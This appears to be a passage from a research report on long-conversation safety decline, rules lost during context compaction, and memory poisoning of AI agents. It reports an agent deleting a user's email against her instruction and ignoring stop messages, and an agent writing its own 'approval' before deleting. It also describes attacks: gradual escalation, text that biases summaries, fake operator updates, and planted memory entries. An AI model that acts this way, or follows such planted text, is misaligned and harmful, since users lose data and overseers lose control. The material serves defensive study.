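Each of these figures is the share of replies at a single depth that were unsafe, so the extra chances a persistent user gets don't explain them. The chance of at least one unsafe reply somewhere in the conversation is even higher.

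The simulated user's messages generally grew safer over the same period. After depth 30 to 40, the classifier rated at least about half of them safe for much of the conversation, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. If the assistant had been reacting only to the latest message, its replies should have recovered. Salmani and Lewis think that earlier requests and partial concessions, still in the context, may have encouraged further concessions.

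The study does not claim to show that accumulated context is the sole cause. A message such as "and what about the next step?" can look harmless by itself and still pursue the original aim. Length, repetition and the assistant's past replies also increased together, and the study included no neutral conversation of equal length to separate their effects. The classifier may have judged late replies more harshly because of the hostile conversation around them. Because the study used only two requests, it can't show how common such declines are.

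*The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI* (2026), which tests how models answer children, provides some evidence that a conversation's content affects whether replies deteriorate. Replies tended to get worse over repeated questions about subjects such as self-harm, sexual content and family, but were generally more stable in ordinary conversations. The number of turns alone would not produce that difference, although there are also more ways to answer badly when the subject is sensitive.

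### What 27 conversations can show

*A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, examined how far assistants endorse a user's unsupported beliefs. Liu, Zheng and colleagues wrote nine fictional users and ran each through three 12-turn conversations, one under each policy: periodic prompts to keep the assistant grounded, a single instruction to adopt a safety-minded persona, or no intervention. Two models then scored the 27 conversations from −1 to 4, with higher scores for more endorsement.

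Periodic grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention. To test whether this could be luck, the researchers calculated how often a difference this large would arise if the two labels were swapped at random within each pair. Nine pairs allow 2⁹, or 512, arrangements, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/512, or about 0.004, and the researchers got 0.008. Even a sample this small can therefore give good evidence that the intervention changed the scores for these nine users.

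The pilot doesn't establish that repetition helps, because periodic grounding and the one-time persona differed by only 0.03 points, with a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.18. The judges scored whole conversations, so the pilot also doesn't show at which turn the assistant began to give way. The researchers removed the intervention prompts before scoring, but a simple program could still identify the policy from the assistant's wording in 56% of cases, against 33% by chance. The judges may have noticed the same differences in wording.

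### What the companies did

Microsoft ran into this problem in the first days of its Bing chatbot, in February 2023. Prakash (2023) described in Fortune an exchange in which the chatbot claimed to feel "betrayed and angry" after its user turned out to be a journalist. Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about that first week, that the problem arose in sessions of 15 or more questions. It believed that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages, which is a form of drift.

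Microsoft soon capped conversations at five turns per session and 50 per day, and cleared the context after each session. It said most users found their answer within five turns, but gave no figures on whether the cap improved the chatbot's behaviour. It began to relax the limits almost immediately. The session limit rose to six turns, and Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing* later reported a daily limit of 120.

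OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards can be less reliable in long interactions, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that violates the safeguards.

OpenAI has since reported large improvements. According to The Decoder, OpenAI said an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in longer, more challenging conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) describes further training to recognise warning signs that build up gradually. It reports that safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others.

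The company ran these tests itself, and its 2026 post gives no starting rates. A 50% increase could be from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. It can't be from 95%, because the result would exceed 100%, so the newer test was probably harder than the earlier one.

In some long chats, Anthropic adds a reminder to the end of the user's message. According to the April 2026 instructions for Claude Opus 4.7, included in Anthropic's *System Prompts*, the reminder helps the model remember its instructions. A user could type a fake reminder in the same place, so the instructions also tell the model that Anthropic never sends reminders that loosen its restrictions, and that it should be wary of any text in the user's turn meant to loosen them.

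### Weighing the remedies

Neither drift nor dilution affects a software block on outside addresses. The remedies below are for behaviour that must be left to the model's judgement.

A turn limit is the crudest of these measures. In the long conversations Salmani and Lewis ran, roughly 70% of the fall in safe replies had happened by the sixth reply, so Bing's limit would have come too late to prevent most of it. A limit does prevent the rest of the decline, and the model refuses more reliably in a new session, but a determined user can start again. A limit would also make work like Maria's four-day steel order impractical.

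Starting a fresh session with a good summary preserves more of the work. The evidence comes from *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026). GPT-4o-mini solved 69% of 48 mathematics problems revealed in stages when its own earlier replies were in the context, and 90% when they were not. In a longer test, models tracked things like budgets and stock levels over 100 turns. With the full history, accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within twenty turns. Accuracy stayed 52 to 59 percentage points higher when a correct summary of the current state replaced the history.

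A separate program calculated that summary, however, and Şenol treats it as an upper bound on what a real summariser could achieve. The failures were also hard to notice from the replies, which stayed much more consistent and coherent than they were accurate. An operator who starts a new session only once the assistant sounds confused may therefore do so too late.

Dropping only the model's replies is a simpler option. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that in real conversations this often reduced answer quality only slightly, as judged by a model. But in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, it hurt performance on coding tasks, which shows that it can also remove something the model needs.

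Starting a new conversation can also make a model less safe, because the old one may contain a warning sign. If a user expresses suicidal intent in one chat and asks an innocent-looking question in the next, the question looks dangerous only to someone who knows about the first chat. OpenAI now has a model write short "safety summaries" of such signs, which it keeps for a limited time and uses only for serious concerns. It reports that this kind of context improved responses across separate chats by 39% and 52% in its two risk categories, but again doesn't give the starting rates. A new session also doesn't remove a false note from persistent memory.

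Reminders repeat the instructions without removing any of the conversation. In the 2024 chatbot experiment, repeating the system prompt helped most in the later turns, but it used up much of the context window, and stronger versions lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge. The ICML pilot is more recent evidence that inserted prompts can help. Gamage's proposal to re-send rules on a schedule has not been tested, and Anthropic's published instructions include no measurement of its own reminder's effect.

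In *The Long Conversation Problem*, a Substack writer who goes by feelthebern complains that Anthropic's long-conversation reminder turns Claude from a collaborator into a "hostile critic", and that users can see the change happen. This is one person's opinion, but most long conversations are harmless, so a reminder that makes the model treat everybody with suspicion has a real drawback.

Training is the most promising remedy because it doesn't interrupt anyone. *TurnWise* (2026) found that training on multi-turn conversations improved answers at every turn and made them decline less as the conversation went on, although it measured general quality rather than safety. Reasoning models' resistance to their own past errors and GPT-5.1's steadiness after a bad takeover also suggest that training can help.

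Researchers can also intervene while the model is running. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction in a model's internal activity that tracks how closely the model keeps to its usual assistant character. Limiting movement along that direction reduced harmful replies when the researchers replayed conversations that had gone wrong. Some had gone wrong because a user slowly escalated, and others even though the user had no hostile intent. These were individual case studies, and a real user might have responded differently to the changed replies.

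Developers can only train against failures they have found, and short tests miss some failures. OpenAI reports that an internal model built to work alone for very long periods behaved in unwanted ways that the company's existing evaluations had not caught. The company paused access, wrote new tests based on what it had seen, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and then restored access with monitoring.

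## Rules lost when a long session is summarised

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that the AI agent OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, had deleted email from her inbox against her instructions. According to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced, she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". When it began deleting anyway, she sent four messages from her phone in about three minutes, starting with a question about what it was doing and ending with "STOP OPENCLAW". It carried on, so she ran to the computer hosting it and killed its processes.

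Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports the loss of hundreds of emails. Yue had used the same workflow on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and she wrote that the agent "lost my original instruction" during the compaction.

The compaction explanation is Yue's own, and nobody has independently confirmed it. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* attributes it to her, Fortune (2026) relays her account, and the OECD's entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, is an AI-generated digest. Yue also said she had earlier removed every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, and she wondered whether she had missed one. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages, since those were new.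 The harness may have held them back until the agent finished its run, but the published accounts don't settle this.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) sensibly proposes blaming the compaction only if a different shortened version of the same history could plausibly have changed the decision. Yue's explanation passes this test because a summary that included her condition might well have stopped the agent. Confirming her explanation would require seeing the summary itself.

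A model that paid more attention to a diluted rule could follow it, because the rule is still in the context. Once compaction has removed a rule from the context, the agent can recover it only if someone states it again or if a copy exists elsewhere, such as in a file that the agent reads.

### From 100,000 tokens to a few hundred

When the history reaches a set number of tokens, the agent pauses, a model summarises the history, and the agent resumes with the summary in its place. According to *Slipstream* (2026), many harnesses do this well before the window is full, because models perform worse on long inputs. *RECAP* (2026) describes how, at the next compaction, the model summarises the earlier summary and everything since. This makes losses permanent. If Friday's summary omits the rule in Maria's Monday message, the next summary can't restore it, because the model never sees that message.

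Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, found that summaries of histories of about 100,000 tokens averaged roughly 350 to 860 tokens, depending on the model, prompt and type of history. The length of a summary hardly depended on the length of the history. One model wrote 672 tokens for a history of 10,000 and 857 for a history ten times longer. A rule in the longer history therefore has to share nearly the same space with ten times as much text. In sessions with tool use, the same open-weight setups kept up to about 90% of rules at 10,000 tokens but at most 36% at 100,000.

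### Why the goal survives and the prohibition doesn't

The summary is meant to let the work continue. Anthropic's default prompt, which Wang and colleagues used in their tests, specifies "the state, next steps, learnings etc." If the summary omits the goal, the agent gets stuck and somebody notices, but when a prohibition is missing, the agent keeps working smoothly, perhaps faster than before. In the screenshot Yue posted, OpenClaw was still sparing messages on a list of mail to keep, so it seems to have retained the task but lost the condition attached to it.

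Summarising a session can also change the task. In one of Wang and colleagues' sessions, the user asked for suggestions about what to delete. The summary recorded the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, so the agent that continued from it appeared to have been told to delete them.

Training can reinforce this tendency. Some developers train models to write summaries by rewarding them when the whole task succeeds. *RECAP* points out that this gives only an indirect and noisy signal about any one summary. Keeping a rule against deleting without approval in the summary earns no reward unless the reward also penalises the deletion. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) makes the related point that this kind of training reduces the average loss of information, but an average hides rare losses, such as that of a rule that matters once in a long session.

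Many goals are also recorded outside the conversation. Salle and colleagues note that a coding agent that forgets what it was building can reread its own files. But a user's instruction such as "don't touch the payment code" may exist only in the chat.

Mentioning constraints in the summary prompt helps only partly. OpenClaw's summary prompt, Pi, has a section for "Constraints & Preferences". The Hermes agent's template, reproduced in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026), has one too, but marks the active task as the most important field. When Wang and colleagues extended Anthropic's prompt with a sentence telling the model to preserve every lasting user constraint, the share of rules kept in long chats rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B.

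Whether a summary keeps a rule also depends on where the user stated it. With the Pi prompt and tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b kept 36% of rules from the first user message, 57% from the middle one and 80% from the last. Wang and colleagues attribute this to distance from the summary prompt, which comes at the end. Halving the history to 50,000 tokens raised the figure for the first message to 59% and barely changed it for the last. Users tend to set out conditions at the start, where they are most likely to be lost.

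### The same request after the rule has gone

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether losing a rule changes what an agent does. Each session began with a rule, continued with a long stretch of harmless work and ended with a request for something the rule prohibited. One of the nine rules was the ban on outside email at Maria's company. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the prohibited effect, such as an email to an outside address, so the main results don't depend on another model's judgement.

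Seven models each attempted the nine tasks three times under seven conditions, which gives 1,323 episodes. Three of the conditions show the basic effect:

| Violation rate | No rule given | Rule in the full history | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
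| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

In the control condition (first column), no rule prohibited the request and the models often carried it out, so the zeros in the second column are due to the rule. DeepSeek carried out the request more often after compaction than with no rule at all. Chen suggests that a summary can make the pending request look routine, but with 27 sessions in each condition, the difference of six violations could be due to chance.

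For five of the models, another model judged whether each compacted context still contained the rule. Agents never violated the rule in the 90 episodes where it was still present, but they violated it in 38% of the 315 where it was missing. In some of these episodes, Chen added text designed to get the rule left out, so the results don't show how often ordinary summaries omit a rule.

A further test on GLM-5.1 gives better evidence that losing the rule causes the violations. GLM never violated the rule when it was visible in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. Given a summary from which Chen had removed the rule, GLM violated it in 60% of runs. Restoring the rule to that summary brought the rate back to zero. Dilution can't explain this, because the violations occurred with the shorter text.

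The effect also depended on the kind of rule. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for five organisational rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on outside email, but by only 6 for four norms that models often respect without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. A safety test that uses only such norms could therefore find few violations even when the harness regularly deletes a company's own rules.

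The placement of the rules made an equally large difference. In a test with three models and the five organisational rules, violations did not rise when the rules were in a system message that the harness preserved. They rose by 50 points when the rules came from a user's instruction, 45 from a memory entry and 33 from a tool.

### One model's summary, another model's decision

Because GLM-5.1 broke no rules after compaction, it looked like a particularly obedient agent. Chen tested this by having one model write the summary and another act on it:

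| Violation rate | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek summarises | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM summarises | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude summarises | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM violated the rules in 53% of runs when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries. Its good record came mainly from the summaries it wrote. Chen overstates the result by concluding that the summariser determines the outcome and the agent does not. With DeepSeek as the summariser, the violation rate ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted as the agent. Each pairing had only 15 runs, but the agent clearly seems to matter as well. Operators who switch to a cheaper summariser can therefore change how well the assistant follows its rules, even if they keep the same main model.

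These percentages come from compaction with a tight word limit. When Chen reduced the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. However, the histories were only a few thousand tokens long, which makes a rule easier to keep. Repeated compaction made the losses worse, and the violation rate reached 78% after four rounds.

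Chen also reproduced the problem with existing software. With the summariser from LangMem, a memory toolkit, DeepSeek violated the rules in 19 of 20 runs and GLM in 14 of 20. A component of Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only recent messages removed the rule every time, and DeepSeek then violated it in all 20 runs.

### Outside text can bias the summary

The model that writes a summary reads the whole history, including web pages and strangers' emails, so an outsider can influence what the summary omits. Chen tried this with bulky but harmless-looking text that competed with the rule for space, and with text that encouraged the summariser to leave the rule out.

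In the main test, neither attack raised the average violation rate above the 30% seen with ordinary compaction. The rates under attack were 26% and 28%. But the attacks did affect models that had coped well with ordinary summaries. Gemini 3.5 Flash's violation rate rose from 4% to 19% with the bulky text, and GLM-5.1's rose from 0% to 22% with the targeted text.

The targeted text had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at first. Chen then tried several wordings against the organisational rules and reached a 65% violation rate. A long adversarial document without such wording produced a 40% violation rate, so the wording added 25 percentage points. A model that resists one known attack may therefore still be vulnerable to variations of it.

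The harm here comes from something that is missing. After compaction, the context may contain no suspicious instruction for a filter to find. Chen tested a prompt that marked outside material as untrusted, and the violation rate stayed above 40%, about the same as with no defence, since marking the material can't bring back a rule that the summary has already omitted. (Biased summaries can also write hostile content into lasting memory, which is a separate attack.)

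### Deletions in a test inbox

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on Yue's account. They gave gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and asked it to suggest which ones to delete but not to act until told. The harness compacted the session at 100,000 tokens with the Pi prompt. A scripted user then sent a message such as "keep going" and never approved a deletion.

Before compaction, the agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of them. When the user restated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number fell to 13.

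The 100 sessions are not fully independent, because they consist of 20 histories, each continued with five different phrases. The summary kept the rule in five of the histories, or 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had dropped the rule (37%), and in 2 of the 25 where it had kept it. The 37% is close to Chen's 38%, although the models and tasks were different.

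Restating the rule is not a reliable remedy, because the agent still broke it in 13 cases where it had been restated. In one, the agent wrote a statement that resembled an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time, and it eventually deleted eight emails.

### What "effective retention" measures

Wang and colleagues built a test suite called ConPACT to study more kinds of rule. They wrote 15 rules, such as "use metric, not imperial" and a ban on sending email for the user. They put each one into long chats, sessions with tool use and research runs, and compacted the result. They then checked whether the summary still contained the rule, and gave a model a choice between an action that obeyed it and one that didn't.

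A raw compliance score is hard to interpret, because a model will often choose the obedient option by luck or habit. Wang and colleagues therefore compare it with two other scores. The baseline is compliance when nobody has given the rule, and the ceiling is compliance when the rule comes immediately before the question, after the summary. *Effective retention* is the share of the possible improvement that remains after compaction:

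$$\text{effective retention}=\frac{c_{\text{compacted}}-c_{\text{baseline}}}{c_{\text{ceiling}}-c_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Suppose compliance is 0.62 after compaction, with a baseline of 0.50 and a ceiling of 0.90. Effective retention is then (0.62 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50), or 0.30. The rule has lost 70% of its possible effect, which is hard to see from the compliance score alone.

Compaction may not cause all of that loss. On histories with tool use, gpt-oss-120b complied in 46% of tests without the rule, 65% with the rule at the start of the full history, and 98% at the ceiling, where the rule is right next to the question. Effective retention would have been only about 0.36 without any compaction, compared with 0.28 with the best open-weight summariser. Most of the shortfall in this case came from dilution, because the full history puts the rule 100,000 tokens away from the question.

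In a more realistic version with six of the rules, the model could write freely and call tools:

| Condition | Compliance |
|---|---|
| Full history, no rule | 28% |
| Full history, rule at the start | 73% |
| After compaction | 32% |
| After compaction, rule added at the end | Nearly 100% |

Here compaction reduced the rule's effect by 41 points compared with the full history, leaving only 4. A tester who reports effective retention should also report the score for the full history, because effective retention alone doesn't show whether the rule was lost in compaction or diluted in the long history.

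### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

Across the ConPACT tests, summaries kept an average of 17% of the rules. Salle and colleagues found that summaries of 44 real coding sessions kept far more, with 81% of users' constraints preserved, or about 75% according to a stricter second judge.

The 17% is an average of 24 results, which range from 0% to 98% and cover eight compaction methods and three kinds of history. Two of the methods were very unlikely to keep a rule from the first message, because one retains only the last five turns and the other uses a small model to cut the text to 500 tokens. Without them, the average is about 23%. GPT-5.4-mini's results, on longer histories, average 50% but vary widely. With the Pi prompt, it kept 98% of the rules in research runs and 7% in long chats. Wang and colleagues created each of those chats artificially by joining well over a hundred separate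 conversations.

The 81% also depends on what the researchers counted. Of the 269 constraints in the real sessions, 96 described features that the user wanted, and those are easy to keep because they are part of the job:

| Type of constraint | Share that the summary dropped |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6% |
| How to go about the work | 36% |
| What not to do or touch | 37% |

Prohibitions were about six times as likely to disappear as feature requests. The last row implies a survival rate of 63% for rules such as "never send email outside the company".

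Much of the remaining difference comes from which model writes the summary. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing software from scratch under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access and an original implementation. Every model used the same harness and the same summary prompt, which asked for constraints that should persist.

| Model | Rules missing from the average summary, out of three | Summaries that lacked all three |
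|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

The survival rate for the same rules ranged from 9% to 83%. On average, about 0.9 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.9 after the tenth. Some of that increase may be due to the mix of models, because the GPT models compacted more often than Claude and so contributed more of the later summaries.

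Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints from real software issues, and none of their six methods kept more than 29% of them, so using real constraints doesn't by itself produce a high survival rate. Those methods used open-weight models or simple truncation, which again suggests that the choice of summariser matters. Neither headline figure can replace a test of the actual product.

### A lost rule is not always a broken one

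Salle and colleagues also checked whether agents went on to break the rules that the summaries had dropped. They write in the main text that cheating began before the first compaction, but in their breakdown by model this holds mainly for Claude Opus 4.6. That model broke a rule in 12 runs, and in 10 of them it did so before any compaction, so a bad summary can't have been the cause in those. GPT-5.4 broke a rule before any compaction in only one of its 11 such runs, and GPT-5.3-Codex in none of its 10.

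Most of the GPT runs broke a rule after a summary that had left it out. But these models' summaries left out rules almost every time, so this sequence is weak evidence that the omissions caused the violations. Comparing dropped rules with kept ones is more informative. After a compaction, agents broke 0.6% of the rules that the summary had dropped and 0.3% of those it had kept. With only 26 violations in total, the difference could easily be chance. In the real coding sessions, agents broke 7 of 24 dropped rules and 26 of 137 kept ones, which is also inconclusive.

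This conflicts with Chen's results less than it seems to, because Chen followed every compaction with a request that the rule prohibited. In ordinary work, a situation where the rule applies may not come up. Half of the dropped constraints in the real sessions never became relevant again. The risk depends on how likely the summary is to lose the rule, how likely the rule is to be relevant afterwards, and what the model does then without it. In Yue's case, the rule was relevant at once because deletion was the obvious next step.

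Standard benchmarks can miss the loss. When Salle and colleagues made the harness compact the session more often, task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed. A company could test a new compaction setting, find no drop in scores and release it without noticing that the summaries no longer contain its users' prohibitions.

### Keeping the rule out of the summary

The simplest remedy is to put a rule where the harness doesn't summarise it. Operators can use the system prompt, and some products offer users something similar. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's compaction replaces the conversation with a summary, but most of the material loaded at startup is automatically restored. OpenClaw has a comparable setting that puts named sections of a rules file, such as "Red Lines", back into the context after compaction, as described in *feat(compaction): make post-compaction context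 sections configurable (#34556)*.

After the deletions, OpenClaw told Yue that it had written her condition into its memory as a hard rule. That helps only if the harness puts the rule back into the context after every compaction. In Chen's tests, a memory entry that became part of the history was nearly as vulnerable to compaction as a typed instruction.

For rules that come up during the conversation, Chen proposes *constraint pinning*, in which the harness stores the rule separately and reinserts its exact wording after each compaction. In the main test, this reduced violations to 0% for all seven models, with or without an attack, and used about 47 tokens. It did so without making the agents overcautious, since they completed 99% of the permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was only in the full history.

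Pinning failed when recent text in the conversation posed as an update from the operator that cancelled the rule. Violations then rose to 17%, but fell to 10% when a label stated that the operator had pinned the rule and that no message could override it. Chen argues that the rest of the increase can't be eliminated within the text, because a model can't reliably tell a genuine update from a good imitation. The operator needs to change rules through a separate channel that outsiders can't write to.

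Pinning a rule also requires identifying it first. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to read each user message as it arrives and add any lasting instruction to a list. The harness appends the list to every summary. Across the three kinds of history, the list contained 90% to 95% of the rules, and compliance rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. The extra processing took at most about 13 seconds per 100,000 tokens.

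Part of that improvement comes from putting the list at the end of the context, close to the next request, which counters dilution as well as loss. For tool-use histories, compliance was 96% with the list and 65% with the complete history.

The extractor still misses some rules, and it did worst on rules about actions, which matter most here. It captured 88% of these, and only 83% in long chats, compared with 97% of preferences. *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), whose method sorts text by type before compaction, also reports that a harness can protect only the constraints its classifier recognises. Rules can also expire. If Maria lifts her ban for one supplier on Wednesday, something has to update the list, or the assistant will keep enforcing the old version.

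The extractor reads only the user's messages, so a stranger's email can't add a rule to the list directly. But the extractor also misses any genuine policy that arrives in a document.

Compacting earlier is less certain to help. Summaries of short histories lose fewer rules, but a harness that compacts at 20,000 tokens instead of 100,000 does so several times as often, and each round could lose a rule. Keeping the first few turns word for word worked perfectly in Chen's tests, where the rule was always at the beginning, but it would not protect a rule given later, such as one Maria typed on Tuesday.

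### Approval outside the model

All of these remedies put the rule back into the context, but they don't ensure that the model obeys it. Anthropic's documentation likewise describes Claude Code's instruction files as "context, not enforced configuration". In the test inbox, an agent deleted email in 13 of 100 sessions even though the rule had just been restated.

The deletion tool in that experiment ran whenever the model called it. If the harness had held each call until the user pressed a button, the agent would have requested deletions but deleted no mail, whatever the summary contained. The approval has to go directly from the user to the harness, because a check that searched the conversation for permission would have accepted the sentence the agent wrote for itself.

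The check also has to cover every route to the action. OpenClaw was running terminal commands on Yue's computer, so a confirmation step in a single email tool might not have stopped it. Giving the agent read-only access would have been safer, because the mail service itself would then have rejected any command to delete. The method for stopping an agent also has to work when the model doesn't follow instructions. Yue's typed messages didn't stop OpenClaw, but killing the process did.

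Software can enforce only the rules it can check, and users who are often asked for approval may click without reading. Neither is much of a problem for the ban on outside email, because a program can compare the address with the company's domain and interrupt Maria only when they differ. A program can't check a rule such as "don't promise suppliers anything we haven't agreed" in the same way, so the rule has to stay in the text, pinned near the latest request, and a person should read the drafts where breaking it would do serious harm.

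## How planted content enters memory and changes later sessions

*Memory poisoning* means causing an assistant to store false or hostile content that affects later sessions. In the earlier example, Maria's assistant saved a false address for invoices from an email that appeared to come from her steel supplier, and used it a week later. Saving the address did no harm in that session, and by the time the assistant used it, the email was no longer in the context and Maria's request contained nothing suspicious.

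### What counts as memory poisoning

An attacker using ordinary prompt injection has to get the text in front of the model each time. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) points out that memory poisoning needs only one successful write. The two attacks often occur together, because a hidden instruction in a web page can tell the assistant what to save. But the email to Maria contained only a false statement that looked worth saving, with no instruction for the assistant.

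Memory poisoning differs from tampering with training data, which changes the model itself. Tampering can affect everyone who uses the model, and nobody can find the change by reading a file. Memory poisoning leaves the model unchanged, so it still works normally for users with clean notes, and Maria could find the false address in her notes and delete it.

An honest mistake in memory, such as an address misread from a genuine letter, can be as harmful in a given session as a planted error. But an attacker chooses a useful error and can word it so that it comes up at the right moment. Deleting the note is enough to correct an honest mistake, but after poisoning someone also has to find the source, such as an email, because the assistant could read it again and save the same line.

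### The loop between sessions and memory

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the process with two formulas. Let $M_t$ be the contents of memory after session $t$, $\tau_t$ the record of that session, and $x_t$ the user's request at its start. Then

$$M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t)$$

$U$ is whatever the harness does to update memory, such as extracting facts, merging entries or linking them. $\rho$ is its method of searching memory, and $c_t$ is the text that this search adds to the context. The memory after a session depends on the earlier memory and on what happened in the session. The text retrieved at the start of a session depends on the memory so far and on the new request.

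The attacker in this model changes one tool result in one session, and the planted text can affect later sessions only through memory. The retrieved text $c_t$ influences what the assistant does in session $t$, and the next memory update uses the record of that session. A false note can therefore produce more false notes each time the assistant acts on it.

For the attack to work, the content has to get through three stages:

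1. **Writing.** The harness stores the attacker's content, or a version that keeps its meaning.
2. **Retrieval.** The harness puts that content into the context of a later session.
3. **Use.** The model's answer or action changes as the attacker intended.

An attack's chance of success is the product of the rates at the three stages of writing, retrieval and action, provided that each rate counts only the cases that passed the previous stage. Suppose the harness writes the note in 95% of attempts and later retrieves 40% of the written notes, and the model acts on 60% of those retrieved. The attack then succeeds in about 23% of attempts (0.95 × 0.40 × 0.60), far less often than the write rate alone would suggest. Halving any one of the three rates halves the chance of success, so a defence can act at any stage.

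The 23% is for a single later session, but a stored note can cause harm in any later session. If it has a 5% chance of causing harm in each of 30 sessions, the chance of harm in at least one is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. This assumes that the sessions are independent, which they rarely are, because the same note stays in memory and people tend to ask for similar things. Maria writes to the supplier every week, so the false address could mislead the assistant repeatedly, while a colleague with the same note who never deals with the supplier might never be affected. In the extreme case where the attack works in all 30 sessions or in none, the chance of harm in at least one session is still 5%.

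### What access the attacker needs

According to *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (Zang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an early attack called AgentPoison (2024) required the attacker to be able to put entries directly into the agent's memory. In MINJA (2025), the attacker sends ordinary messages to the agent without directly accessing its memory. This attack works only if the agent saves those messages in a memory that also serves the victim, such as one shared by several users.

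Maria's notes are her own, so the original MINJA attack could not reach them. It would be a more serious threat if the whole purchasing department shared one memory.

In most of the 2026 work, the attacker controls only a document, web page, email or tool result that the assistant reads during a normal task. Zang and colleagues adapted MINJA to this setting and tested it on 12 combinations of agent software and memory system. On average, the text saved to memory still carried the attacker's aim in 58% of attempts, and the agent later acted on it in 48% of all attempts. So MINJA's method of composing the text can still work without shared memory, though less reliably than the newer attacks described below.

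### Four routes into memory

Dash and colleagues identify four ways in which agents write to long-term memory:

- The agent obeys an explicit instruction to remember something.
- The system prompt tells the agent to save useful information, and the model decides what qualifies.
- Compaction turns a session into a summary that the harness keeps for later sessions.
- The agent turns a finished task into a reusable procedure, often called a skill.

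Only the first route needs an instruction. In the compaction route, an outsider who can bias a summary may be able to insert a false claim as well as get a rule removed, which adds to the risk described in the previous section. A false procedure can be worse than a false fact because the agent follows it whenever a similar task comes up.

Dash and colleagues trace these routes to nine weaknesses. Two are in the model, which can't reliably separate instructions from data or track where a statement came from. Two are in the prompts. The policy on what to save is often vague, and compaction prompts usually don't distinguish trusted from untrusted sources. The other five are in the harness. It mixes all sources in one context, stores what the model selects without checking it, and saves new procedures without checking them either. An outsider can also send enough text to trigger compaction while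 the hostile content is still in the context. Some agents also revise their procedures after each use and treat every step that ran without an error as sound, so later versions can build on a harmful step.

The researchers' benchmark, MPBench, has 3,240 tests covering six kinds of attack. After each task, a language model checked whether the agent's memory contained the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. The researchers then opened a new session on a related subject and checked whether the agent's behaviour reflected the stored entry. They ran the tests on OpenClaw and on Hermes, another open-source agent.

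| Attack | OpenClaw: written | OpenClaw: written entries that later had an effect | Hermes: written | Hermes: written entries that later had an effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command to remember something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| Command that takes effect when the user gives a common reply, such as "yes" | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| Repeated claim that compaction treats as important | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
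| False fact that fits the agent's policy on what to save | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| Invented record of a successful past task | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| Task that leads the agent to save a harmful procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% |

Dash and colleagues report an average "attack success rate" of 50% across the two agents, but this counts only writing to memory. Multiplying the two rates in each row and averaging the results gives about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

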